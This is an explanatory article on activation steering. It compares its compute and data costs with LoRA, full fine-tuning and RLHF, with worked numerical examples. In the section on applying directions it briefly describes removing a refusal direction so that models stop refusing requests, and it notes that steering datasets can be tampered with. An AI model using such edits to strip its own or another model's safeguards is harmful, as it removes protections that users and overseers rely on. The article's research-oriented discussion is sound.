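# Steering language models as an alignment method: its cost against reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and the access to model internals it needs

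## What steering is and what is claimed for it

Steering changes what a trained language model does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, leaving its weights unchanged. For example, a developer who wants more truthful answers can add the same small adjustment to the model's internal state at every word it writes. Researchers also call this activation steering or activation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and uses the wider name "representation engineering" because it also covers methods that change the model permanently.

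Developers normally make a language model helpful and keep it from giving harmful answers by training it further, which takes a lot of computing power and often a lot of human labour. Steering is of interest for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, largely because it could provide some of the same control at much lower cost. However, it usually requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models do not have.

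### From text to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table to get a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers.

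Each layer updates a token's vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can come to represent what the word refers to. A small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector. The running total is the residual stream, which Wehner and colleagues liken to the intermediate memory of a program. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

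A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Parameters, or weights, are the entries of the lookup table and of the matrices inside the layers. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. Activations are the values the model computes for a given text at each layer and token, so changing one word of the prompt changes them. A download of Llama 3 8B contains eight billion weights but no activations, which exist only while the model runs. For each token, the model computes about 131,000 residual stream values (32 layers times 4,096).

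### What the established methods change, and what they use up

Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples, each a prompt paired with the answer the developer would like. For each example, the training program measures how improbable the desired answer is under the model. It then works backwards through the layers to compute how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. It requires good example answers and far more memory than running the model, because the machine has to hold a correction for each weight as well as the weight itself. It also produces a second model file as large as the first. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, also note the risk of catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old abilities as it gains new ones.

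Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also changes the model's weights, but it trains the model to earn a high score instead of to reproduce ready-made answers. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices, commonly on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights to raise the scores. *YaPO* (2026) describes this as the standard approach to aligning language models. Beyond the resources fine-tuning uses, RLHF needs human comparisons, a second network and a great deal of generated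 text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer alternative, drops the reward model but still trains on preference pairs.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) defines low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small rank-r matrices to adapt them. Where the model used a weight matrix W, it now uses W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at r = 8 hold 65,536 in total. LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, but it still requires a backward pass, and Ostermann and colleagues note that standard LoRA needs about as much training data. The developer can remove the added matrices to recover the original model.

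Prompting changes only the input text, by adding an instruction or putting a few worked examples before the question. It needs no training and no access beyond the ability to send text. The added text takes up room in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the model has to process the extra tokens on every request. The results can also vary with the phrasing and the order of the examples.

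### The steering equation

In its basic form steering is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

- h is the residual stream vector for one token at one chosen layer, as the model has just computed it.
- v is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers as long as h, meant to produce one behaviour.
- α is the steering strength, a single number that multiplies v.
- h′ is the vector that the next layer receives in place of h.

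The program running the model usually repeats the addition for every token of the answer. All the later layers then process h′ using their ordinary weights. For Llama 3 8B, v is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Usually, v is a difference in means, which is the average activation on examples of a behaviour minus the average on examples of its opposite. For example, the two sets could contain the same questions, one with an instruction to answer honestly and the other with an instruction to lie.

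The steering strength, α, can be adjusted continuously. A larger α pushes harder towards the target behaviour, a negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), one of the early papers on the method, contrasts this with prompting, where a token is either present or absent.

Steering is a crude operation, and its usefulness depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction in its activation space. If so, moving h along that direction strengthens the concept, and the later layers process it as if it had come from the text. Ostermann and colleagues assume only that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough to work with, not that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model.

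Steering is less distinct from training than the equation suggests. Wehner and colleagues point out that adding a steering vector inside an MLP layer is equivalent to adding it to the layer's bias term, a set of constants that belongs to the weights. A developer could therefore store some steering vectors in the model file instead of editing activations directly. Some steering methods also need training. A difference in means doesn't, but ReFT (representation fine-tuning) uses gradient training to learn matrices that alter activations. Wehner and colleagues place methods like ReFT on a spectrum between representation engineering and fine-tuning.

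### Four premises

The case for steering as an alignment method is that it needs less compute and data than fine-tuning or RLHF and can be combined with other alignment methods. Its claimed drawback is that it requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change a model's activations and weights, so only people with that access can use it.

Steering is said to need less compute than training because it requires no backward pass. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* lists efficiency as the first advantage of its method, since any machine that can run the model can also find and apply a vector. According to Wehner and colleagues, steering adds negligible compute to each answer. These claims cover computing the vector and adding it, but not searching for a layer and strength that work, or the testing needed to be confident in them. The saving also depends heavily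 on which training method steering is compared with, because LoRA needs far less compute than RLHF.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) makes the usual claim that reinforcement learning needs large datasets, while a steering vector can work with a few hundred examples written by another model. Wehner and colleagues suggest this is because the model already represents many human concepts, so steering only has to find one and strengthen it, whereas training might have to teach it. This is plausible, but examples that are enough to find an existing concept would not be enough to teach the model a new one, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that fine-tuning is more flexible. A fair test would also compare how much data each method needs to reach the same result, since using a tenth of the data is no saving if the effect is also a tenth as large.

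The claim that steering "combines with other methods" can mean several things, and success at one is weak evidence about the others. A developer may steer a model that has already gone through RLHF, which is what Wehner and colleagues mean when they recommend layering imperfect safeguards. A developer may also apply several vectors at once, such as one for honesty and another for politeness. Steering can also be used during training. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) injects vectors while the model learns, so that they influence the weight updates.

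Steering's own proponents concede that it needs access to a model's internals. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains one network to produce steering vectors for another, lists the need for this white-box access among its limitations and adds that prompting does not share it. Prompting needs only black-box access, which lets a user send inputs and read outputs. Fine-tuning and RLHF also require more than this, because they change the model's weights, so the disadvantage *HyperSteer* describes is relative to prompting. Whether steering is also at a disadvantage relative to training depends on what access model providers offer to outsiders.

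### A current statement of the case

In a paper presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering should be treated as a standard way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. To support this, they rate each method on eight criteria. A plus means that the literature commonly demonstrates the quality under standard conditions, and a minus means that it systematically reports a limitation or drawback. A zero means that the evidence is mixed, that there are too few studies, or that results depend heavily on the task.

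| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity | Compute efficiency | Data efficiency | Composability | Usability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
| Full fine-tuning and RLHF | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| LoRA | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | − | + |
| Steering, difference-based | + | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| Steering, optimization-based | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
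| Steering, sparse autoencoder | 0 | + | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | + |

Generalization means that the change carries over to situations absent from the examples. Specificity means that it leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and composability means that several adaptations can be combined without harmful interactions. The three steering rows differ in where the vector comes from. Difference-based methods subtract activations, as in the difference in means. Optimization-based methods such as ReFT learn the intervention by gradient training. The third kind uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into many features, some of which a developer can use for steering.

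The claim that steering needs less compute and data than full fine-tuning and RLHF is well supported for difference-based steering. It is poorly supported for sparse autoencoders, whose training can take billions of recorded activations, and the evidence for optimization-based steering is mixed on both compute and data. Difference-based steering also has the weakest generalization rating of the three steering families, while fine-tuning and RLHF are each rated a plus.

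Steering's advantage depends just as much on the method it is compared with. Difference-based steering and LoRA both get a plus for compute, so steering has an advantage over LoRA only on data. Prompting gets a plus for both data and compute and needs no access to the model's internals, so a developer who only wanted to save those resources would write a better prompt. In these ratings, difference-based steering's advantages over prompting are reliability and specificity.

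All three kinds of steering get a zero for composability. For difference-based steering, the cited evidence is that vectors applied together can interfere with one another, so the rating bears only indirectly on steering a model that has been through RLHF. Ostermann and colleagues treat steering such a model as a separate open problem and warn that it might circumvent what the earlier training put in place. The eight criteria do not include access to model internals.

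The ratings are only a rough guide. Ostermann and colleagues summarised published results without running new experiments, and they set aside differences in how well each method performs. They call their assessments "indicative rather than definitive". Some entries are debatable even by the paper's own account. LoRA has a plus for composability, for example, but the main text says that combining several LoRA modules cleanly remains challenging.

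Their advice on choosing a method is also more modest than the row of pluses might suggest. They recommend fine-tuning and RLHF for changes that should be global, persistent and broad, and steering for changes that should be temporary or depend on context. Much of what people want from alignment, such as honesty or refusing dangerous requests, calls for global and persistent changes. Under that advice, steering would mostly supplement RLHF, and the argument would depend more on the premise about combining methods than on the two about cost.

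## How steering directions are found and applied

Anyone who steers a model must choose an operation to perform on the activations, such as adding a fixed vector at layer 15, and a way to compute the numbers in that vector. In the note *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, the computer scientist John Hewitt calls the equation that changes the activations the form, and the procedure that produces its numbers the estimator. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compares steering vectors estimated by difference in means with those estimated by gradient descent. Both have the form h + αv, so any difference in how well they work must come from the estimator.

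Comparisons between steering and fine-tuning often change both the form of the intervention and the method used to set its parameters. If LoRA outperforms a difference-in-means vector, for instance, the cause could be LoRA's more flexible form or its training by gradient descent.

### Difference in means

The simplest estimator needs only two prompts. In activation addition, the method of the 2023 activation engineering paper, the developer runs the model on a contrasting pair, records the residual stream at one layer and subtracts. With a pair that Ostermann and colleagues give as an example, this is:

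v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

The subtraction captures every difference between the two prompts, including ones the developer doesn't care about, such as how common each word is or what usually follows it. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) reduces this problem by using many pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) defines its vector as the mean of the pair differences:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(pᵢ⁺) − h(pᵢ⁻)]

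N is the number of pairs, pᵢ⁺ is the text in pair i that shows the behaviour, and pᵢ⁻ is the text that doesn't. In the original version of CAA, both texts contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, where the developer records the activations. Incidental differences that vary from pair to pair tend to average out. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), which builds a vector for prejudice, gives this as the reason for using multiple pairs.

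CAA is a difference in means, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages. The two sets of prompts therefore don't need to be paired or equal in size. *Selective Steering* (2026) also divides the vector by its length, so that α alone determines the size of the change. One forward pass per prompt is enough to compute a vector for every layer.

### A worked example

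Suppose a model has a residual stream of only three numbers, and a developer wants more polite replies to complaints. The developer writes two complaints and gives each one to the model twice, once with an instruction to be polite and once with an instruction to be rude. The activations are:

| | Polite | Rude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, −1, 1) |
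| Mean | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |

The steering vector is v = (2, 0, 1). Its second entry is 0 because the second number rose by 1 in one pair and fell by 1 in the other.

For a new complaint, the model computes h = (1, 2, 1). In this simplified example, h comes from the last layer and the vocabulary has three words. The model stores an output vector for each word: (1, 0, 1) for "sorry", (0, 1, 1) for "whatever" and (2, −2, 0) for "umbrella". A word's score is the dot product of its output vector with h, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For "sorry" this is 1×1 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 2. A word's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each word's score.

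With α = 1, the steered activation is h′ = (1, 2, 1) + (2, 0, 1) = (3, 2, 2), and the score of "sorry" rises from 2 to 5. The next table gives the scores at four strengths, with probabilities in brackets.

| α | h′ | "sorry" | "whatever" | "umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2, 0) | −1 (4.7%) | 2 (95.2%) | −6 (under 0.1%) |
| 0 | (1, 2, 1) | 2 (26.8%) | 3 (72.7%) | −2 (0.5%) |
| 1 | (3, 2, 2) | 5 (70.5%) | 4 (26.0%) | 2 (3.5%) |
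| 5 | (11, 2, 6) | 17 (26.9%) | 8 (under 0.1%) | 18 (73.1%) |

Each unit of α adds 3 to the score of "sorry", 1 to "whatever" and 4 to "umbrella". At low strengths, "umbrella" still scores too low to affect the output much, but it overtakes "sorry" at α = 4, and beyond that the model mostly produces nonsense. Real models also deteriorate when steered too strongly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes most of the loss of quality to steering that moves activations outside the region from which the model can generate valid text.

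Steering is usually applied in a middle layer, and the later layers could distort the push. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested how much this happens. They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, at different activations that the model can reach. Within a layer, these matrices were strongly correlated, so a layer responds to a small push in much the same way across texts. This supports the simple arithmetic above for small pushes, but not for large ones.

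### Where averages go wrong

*Selective Steering* describes the difference vector as the direction that best separates the two sets of activations. Strictly, it only separates their means. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a neural network that generates particle-physics data, writes out what the difference in means maximizes. For a direction ξ and class means m and m′, it is:

J(ξ) = (ξ · (m − m′))² / (ξ · ξ)

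This formula does not account for the spread of activations within each set. If activations vary widely along the chosen direction for unrelated reasons, the sets can overlap heavily even when their means are far apart. The paper also tests a Fisher vector, computed with an older statistical method that accounts for this spread.

A second weakness is that opposite effects cancel in the average. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* notes that individual pairs can respond strongly while their mean response is close to zero. In the politeness example, the number that cancelled was presumably noise. But if a model represented politeness differently in formal and casual conversations, averaging over both could cancel part of what the developer wanted.

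The steering direction also depends on the examples used to compute it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes methods that remove inconsistent pairs before averaging, and others that rescale activations so that a few very large ones don't dominate. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) warns that developers have not always reviewed steering datasets carefully or protected them from tampering. A mislabelled pair adds its difference to the average with the wrong sign. In their work on gender bias, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans use no labels and instead weight examples by probabilities.

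### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Instead of calculating v from recorded activations, a developer can train it. The model's weights stay frozen and v holds the only trainable numbers, 4,096 of them for one layer of Llama 3 8B. The training program adds the current v on every pass and otherwise proceeds as in supervised fine-tuning. The simplest objective is also the same:

L(v) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, v)

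where yᵢ is the desired answer to prompt xᵢ and p is the probability that the steered model gives it. Hewitt adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Penalties of this kind discourage a vector from changing the model's output more than the task requires.

BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization) trains on preferences. Each example has a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour, and an answer y⁻ that doesn't. At each step, the program picks a sign d, either +1 or −1, adds dv to the activations, and minimizes:

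−log σ( dβ [ log (p(y⁺|x, dv) / p(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x, dv) / p(y⁻|x)) ] )

The two fractions compare the steered model with the unsteered one, β is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the reward model for RLHF. The loss falls when d is +1 if adding v favours y⁺ over y⁻, and when d is −1 if subtracting v favours y⁻ over y⁺. The objective is close to DPO's, except that training changes only v, and v has to work in both directions.

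RePS (reference-free preference steering) also trains in both directions. It builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so the basic objective needs no comparison with an unsteered reference model.

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) learns a single vector w that both detects a concept and steers towards it. During training, each token's detection score is the dot product of w and the token's hidden state h, or zero if that is negative. The average of the highest scores in the text determines how strongly w is added to the hidden states. A penalty keeps most of the other scores close to zero.

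Trained vectors can produce large changes in behaviour. In *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, an independent experimenter trained one vector per layer on Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no chat training. With the vectors added, the model imitated a chat model, referring to itself as an AI assistant and ending its turns properly. This is one experiment on a small model, but the behaviour is much broader than the single concepts targeted in most steering papers.

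*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* lists three drawbacks of gradient-based methods: more complex training, more settings to tune and vectors that are harder to interpret. The vectors are harder to interpret because gradient descent accepts any direction that lowers the loss, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that large families of different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. In the politeness example, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 2) are about 75 degrees apart, yet both change the three word scores exactly as (2, 0, 1) does. A vector that works is therefore weak evidence that the developer has found the model's own representation of politeness.

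Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, one of them writing with negative sentiment. This would be impossible if the strength of a concept were simply the distance along its direction. He also trained two vectors for separate tasks whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. One could object that he optimized these vectors to behave strangely and that a difference in means would be more natural. He replies that he sees no reason to call averages of activations more natural, and that trained vectors steer better anyway. His experiments show that a direction need not have one meaning at every strength, but not how often an ordinary steering vector changes meaning unintentionally. They are also compatible with the local linearity that Skifstad and colleagues found, because a layer can respond linearly to small changes and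 differently to large ones.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions before anyone chooses a behaviour. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the two constant vectors b to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + γ Σⱼ fⱼ, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the feature values with weight γ. The penalty makes the autoencoder describe each activation with few features.

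Each feature j has a column dⱼ in W_dec, the direction the decoder adds when the feature is active. A developer can use dⱼ as the steering vector, so that h′ = h + αdⱼ. The developer can also set the feature to a chosen value c, with h′ = h + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ.

But the developer first has to find the right feature among tens of thousands. Researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and write a label for what those texts have in common, or have another language model write it. Once the autoencoder and its labels exist, finding a feature to try for a new behaviour can be as simple as searching the labels.

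The labels can mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. Features also turned out to be vaguer than they first seemed. One labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. A label also describes when a feature is active, but a developer who steers with the feature needs to know what effect adding it will have. The dictionary may also lack the feature the developer wants.

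Steering along even an accurately labelled feature's direction can disturb other features, because the decoder's directions are not all at right angles to each other. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, a push of 10 along one also moves the activation by 3 along the other. A forum comment under the title *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering* argues that the most precise steering vector for a feature would be at right angles to all the other features' directions. With 65,536 features and 4,096 dimensions, those other directions will generally span the whole space, so no such vector exists.

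### Ways of applying a direction

Constant addition gives every activation the same push, even if the model is already behaving as intended. A developer can instead choose a target value t for the dot product v·h and move the activation just far enough to reach it:

h′ = h + ((t − v·h) / (v·v)) v

Skifstad and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that reaches the target. In the politeness example, v·v = 5. The new complaint (1, 2, 1) has v·h = 3, so for a target of 10 the formula adds (10 − 3)/5 = 1.4 copies of v. An already polite activation, such as (3, 1, 2), has v·h = 8 and needs only 0.4 copies.

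Setting t to zero removes the direction from the activation. Researchers have stopped models from refusing requests by removing a direction associated with refusal in this way. But zero isn't always neutral. In the example, the mean rude activation has v·h = 3, so a target of zero would push the model well past ordinary rudeness. Cyberey and colleagues also use a projection-based method to control gender bias. *MidSteer* argues that naive steering often disturbs unrelated features, and develops affine maps, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant. It covers both erasing a concept and replacing one with another. *Selective Steering* uses a different method that keeps the length of the activation fixed.

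Some behaviours are desirable only in certain situations. A model should refuse to help make a weapon but shouldn't refuse everything. Conditional steering uses a second vector c to detect the situation, and a threshold θ:

h′ = h + αv if c·h > θ; otherwise h′ = h

For refusals, c could be the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, and v the difference between refusing and complying. Ordinary requests then pass through unchanged, as long as the detector works. If it misses a harmful request, steering provides no protection, and if a harmless question about poisons crosses the threshold, the model refuses it. Raising θ reduces these mistaken refusals, but the detector then misses more harmful requests.

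A developer must also choose which tokens to steer. CAA adds its vector at every token after the user's prompt. Skifstad and colleagues change only the most recent token, but at every layer. Wu (2025) notes in *On representation steering* that ReFT edits the user's prompt tokens, so it affects the answer only through later tokens' attention to the prompt. According to Skifstad and colleagues, there are too many subsets of tokens to search, the best subset depends on the model, and existing choices are largely rules of thumb.

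### Searching for a layer and a strength

None of the estimators tells the developer which layer to steer or how hard. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* describes computing the difference in means "at the most effective layer", but someone has to find that layer first. The usual method is trial and error:

1. Obtain a candidate vector for each layer under consideration.
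2. Choose a range of strengths, and for each combination of layer and strength generate answers to prompts that played no part in making the vector.
3. Score the answers for the target behaviour and for general quality, often with another language model as the judge.
4. Keep the combination with the strongest behaviour among those of acceptable quality, and check it on fresh prompts.

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so trying 10 strengths at each layer takes 320 rounds of generating and scoring. The developer can compute vectors for all 32 layers at once by taking a difference in means, but has to train a separate vector for each layer when using gradient descent. Sparse autoencoder features are available only for layers on which someone has trained an autoencoder.

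Strengths don't transfer from one vector to another. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* uses strengths of 0.25 and 0.5 for the difference in means but 3 and 4 for the Fisher vector in the same network. Strengths don't transfer between layers either, because the typical length of an activation varies from layer to layer. To account for this, Skifstad and colleagues set the target at each layer to λμₖ, where μₖ is the length of the difference in means at layer k, so the developer tunes only λ instead of a separate target for each layer.

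Steering several layers at once makes the strengths harder to choose, since a push at layer 5 changes what arrives at layer 6. Trying 10 strengths at each of 32 layers would mean testing 10³² combinations. Skifstad and colleagues avoid this search by using the linear quadratic regulator, a method from control engineering. They approximate each layer by its Jacobian, then calculate pushes that balance getting close to the targets against keeping changes to the activations small. During generation, each push depends on how far the current activation is from its target, so the program corrects errors as they appear. The developer still has to choose λ and the penalties by experiment.

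Measurements of the activations can also narrow the search. *Selective Steering* picks layers by how well they separate the positive and negative examples, and *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses the geometry of the activations to predict which behaviours will be hard to steer and where to look. These shortcuts assume that a direction that separates two sets of texts also controls what the model writes, which isn't guaranteed. Hewitt's results are another reason to test the exact strength the developer plans to use, since good behaviour at one strength may be weak evidence of good behaviour at another.

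### Steering as a change to the weights

The equivalence between a steering vector and a bias term, which Wehner and colleagues pointed out, follows in one line. The last step of an MLP multiplies a vector x by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, the bias. Adding αv to the result gives:

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

Adding a steering vector v at strength α to a bias b gives another bias, b + αv, and a developer can add a bias if the model has none. Training a constant vector by gradient descent is therefore the same as fine-tuning only a model's bias, which is effectively what the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment did at every layer. The two are equivalent only if the developer steers every token at a fixed strength. A bias acts on the user's prompt as well as the answer, so it can't reproduce a vector that applies only to the answer.

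LoRA at rank 1 is slightly more flexible. Its matrix B has a single column b (a different vector from the bias above) and its matrix A has a single row a, so the layer computes:

(W + ba)x = Wx + (a·x)b

A rank-1 LoRA update always adds a multiple of the same direction, b, but the multiple, a·x, depends on the input. If a·x is 1.5 for one token and −0.2 for the next, the update adds 1.5b to the first and subtracts 0.2b from the second. Constant steering is the special case in which a·x is the same for every token. At rank 8, LoRA adds eight directions, each with its own input-dependent weight. Steering to a target value amounts to a rank-1 change plus a constant, because its strength is also a linear function of the activation. No single bias or low-rank matrix can reproduce the threshold in conditional steering, which switches abruptly between on and off.

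This equivalence was central to a dispute in late 2026. A widely read blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by writing a program that edited the small model's weights without training. The post presented this as a new way of optimizing neural networks. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the procedure. Astra had found that the small model often got stuck repeating itself, generated short synthetic texts with and without repetition, and used them to build a direction for looping. It then wrote that direction into the output matrices of selected MLPs. The edited model shifts its activations along a fixed direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations.

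This weight edit was therefore equivalent to input-dependent steering, and it was estimated by contrasting two sets of texts. Wang and colleagues improved the result by keeping Astra's direction and training a separate "sensing vector", which plays the role of a in the LoRA equation, to set the strength. They also found that Astra's synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's own answers. Both gains came from changing how the vectors were estimated, and neither depended on whether the change was stored in the weights or applied while the model ran.

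## Does steering need less compute?

Steering a model takes compute for four tasks: finding the direction, searching for a layer and strength that work, running the steered model, and redoing the work when the model changes. LoRA, full fine-tuning and RLHF have equivalents of all four. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) divide compute use similarly and warn that a method that adds almost no compute during generation may have needed a lot to set up.

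### The price of a token

The forward token, the work of passing one token through the whole model once, is a convenient unit for comparing methods. It takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a standard approximation that *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 14 billion operations.

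Training costs more per token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts the multiplications for a weight matrix with N rows and N columns:

- N² to compute the layer's output in the forward pass
- N² to carry the error back to the layer below
- N² to compute a correction for every weight in the matrix

Full fine-tuning does all three, so training on one token takes as much compute as a forward pass on three tokens. LoRA freezes the matrix and replaces the third item with 6NR, where R is the rank. With N = 4,096 and R = 8, the total is about 2.01N², so training on one token with LoRA takes about as much compute as a forward pass on two.

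Training fewer parameters than LoRA saves almost no further compute. Ostermann and colleagues note that ReFT trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, but LoRA's small matrices account for only 0.6% of its compute in this example. A steering vector trained by gradient descent saves compute because the backward pass can stop at the steered layer. For a layer halfway up the model, this reduces the compute to about 1.5 forward tokens.

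### A worked example with 7 billion parameters

Suppose a developer has 500 pairs of contrasting texts, each text 100 tokens long. To test a setting, the developer generates 50 answers of 200 tokens each, which takes 10,000 forward tokens. Every method gets the same texts, although some may need more examples than others. The table gives the compute for each method in forward tokens.

| Method | Finding the direction or weights | Searching | Running | When the model changes |
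|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 100,000 | 500,000 | One addition per token | Recompute and search again |
| Trained vectors at ten layers | 4.5 million | 500,000 | One addition per token | Retrain and search again |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Up to 1.5 billion, or none if a suitable autoencoder is public | 50,000 per feature tried | One addition per token | Update the autoencoder and search again |
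| LoRA | 600,000 | 2.45 million | None after merging | Retrain |
| Full fine-tuning | 900,000 | 3.65 million | None | Retrain |
| RLHF | 320 million | 320 million per extra run | None | Run again |

For the difference in means, reading the 1,000 texts takes 100,000 forward tokens and yields a vector for every layer. Testing 10 layers at 5 strengths each, or 50 settings, takes another 500,000 tokens, which is five sixths of the total. That total excludes reading the test prompts and using another model to judge the answers.

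Training LoRA for three passes through the same texts takes 600,000 forward tokens, the same as the difference in means and its search together. LoRA also needs a search, mainly over the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training and testing at five learning rates brings LoRA's total to 3.05 million forward tokens, about five times as many as steering.

But the search may be unnecessary. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer who knows one can guess the other. Ordinary supervised training would also use only the texts that show the desired behaviour, which halves the compute. A single such run, with testing, takes 310,000 forward tokens of compute, about half as much as steering. On these assumptions, steering could need between one-fifth and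 two times the compute that LoRA needs.

Training a vector at each of ten layers takes more compute than LoRA, even when LoRA is trained at five learning rates. If the layers are spread evenly, the average run takes 450,000 forward tokens, and ten runs plus the search take 5 million. A developer who chooses a middle layer beforehand needs only 500,000. Real runs can also be much smaller. Jin and colleagues cite about 666 trillion operations per concept for ReFT-r1, roughly what a 7-billion-parameter model uses to read 48,000 tokens.

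The search for a steering strength can be smaller too. To reproduce one steering method as a baseline, Jin and colleagues tried 11 strengths on 10 prompts for each concept and chose the best strength using 5 of the prompts. With answers capped at 256 tokens, this takes up to about 28,000 forward tokens per concept at one layer. That may be enough for a benchmark of writing topics, but five prompts would be weak evidence that a vector reliably prevents harmful answers.

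Token counts understate how long the search takes, because a model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. In Jin and colleagues' measurements, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, took 35 milliseconds to read a whole prompt and 34 milliseconds to generate each token. Generating many answers in parallel makes up for much of this delay. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured about 9,200 tokens per second for a steered model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that speed, the search would take under a minute, and a 7-billion-parameter model would presumably need a few minutes.

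*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that computing its steering signal and finding where to apply it took about 15 minutes. At this scale, the difference in compute between steering and training a small LoRA will rarely decide which one a developer uses, but the difference in memory might. The method in that paper needed no more GPU memory than running the model does, whereas training a LoRA also requires storing data for the backward pass. A developer whose machine can barely run the model can compute a difference in means but may be unable to train a LoRA.

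### Why RLHF costs so much more

Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate its own training text. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab sampled 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, or about 320,000 in total. A program could check those answers automatically. RLHF scores answers differently, but it repeats the same cycle of generating answers, scoring them and updating the model.

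If an RLHF run used 320,000 answers of 200 tokens each, the model would write 64 million tokens. Each token would take at least as much compute as five single-token forward passes: one to write it, one for a reward model of the same size to read it, and three to update the weights. The total is at least 320 million passes, more than 500 times the compute for the difference in means and its search. This excludes fitting the reward model and any other networks the training uses.

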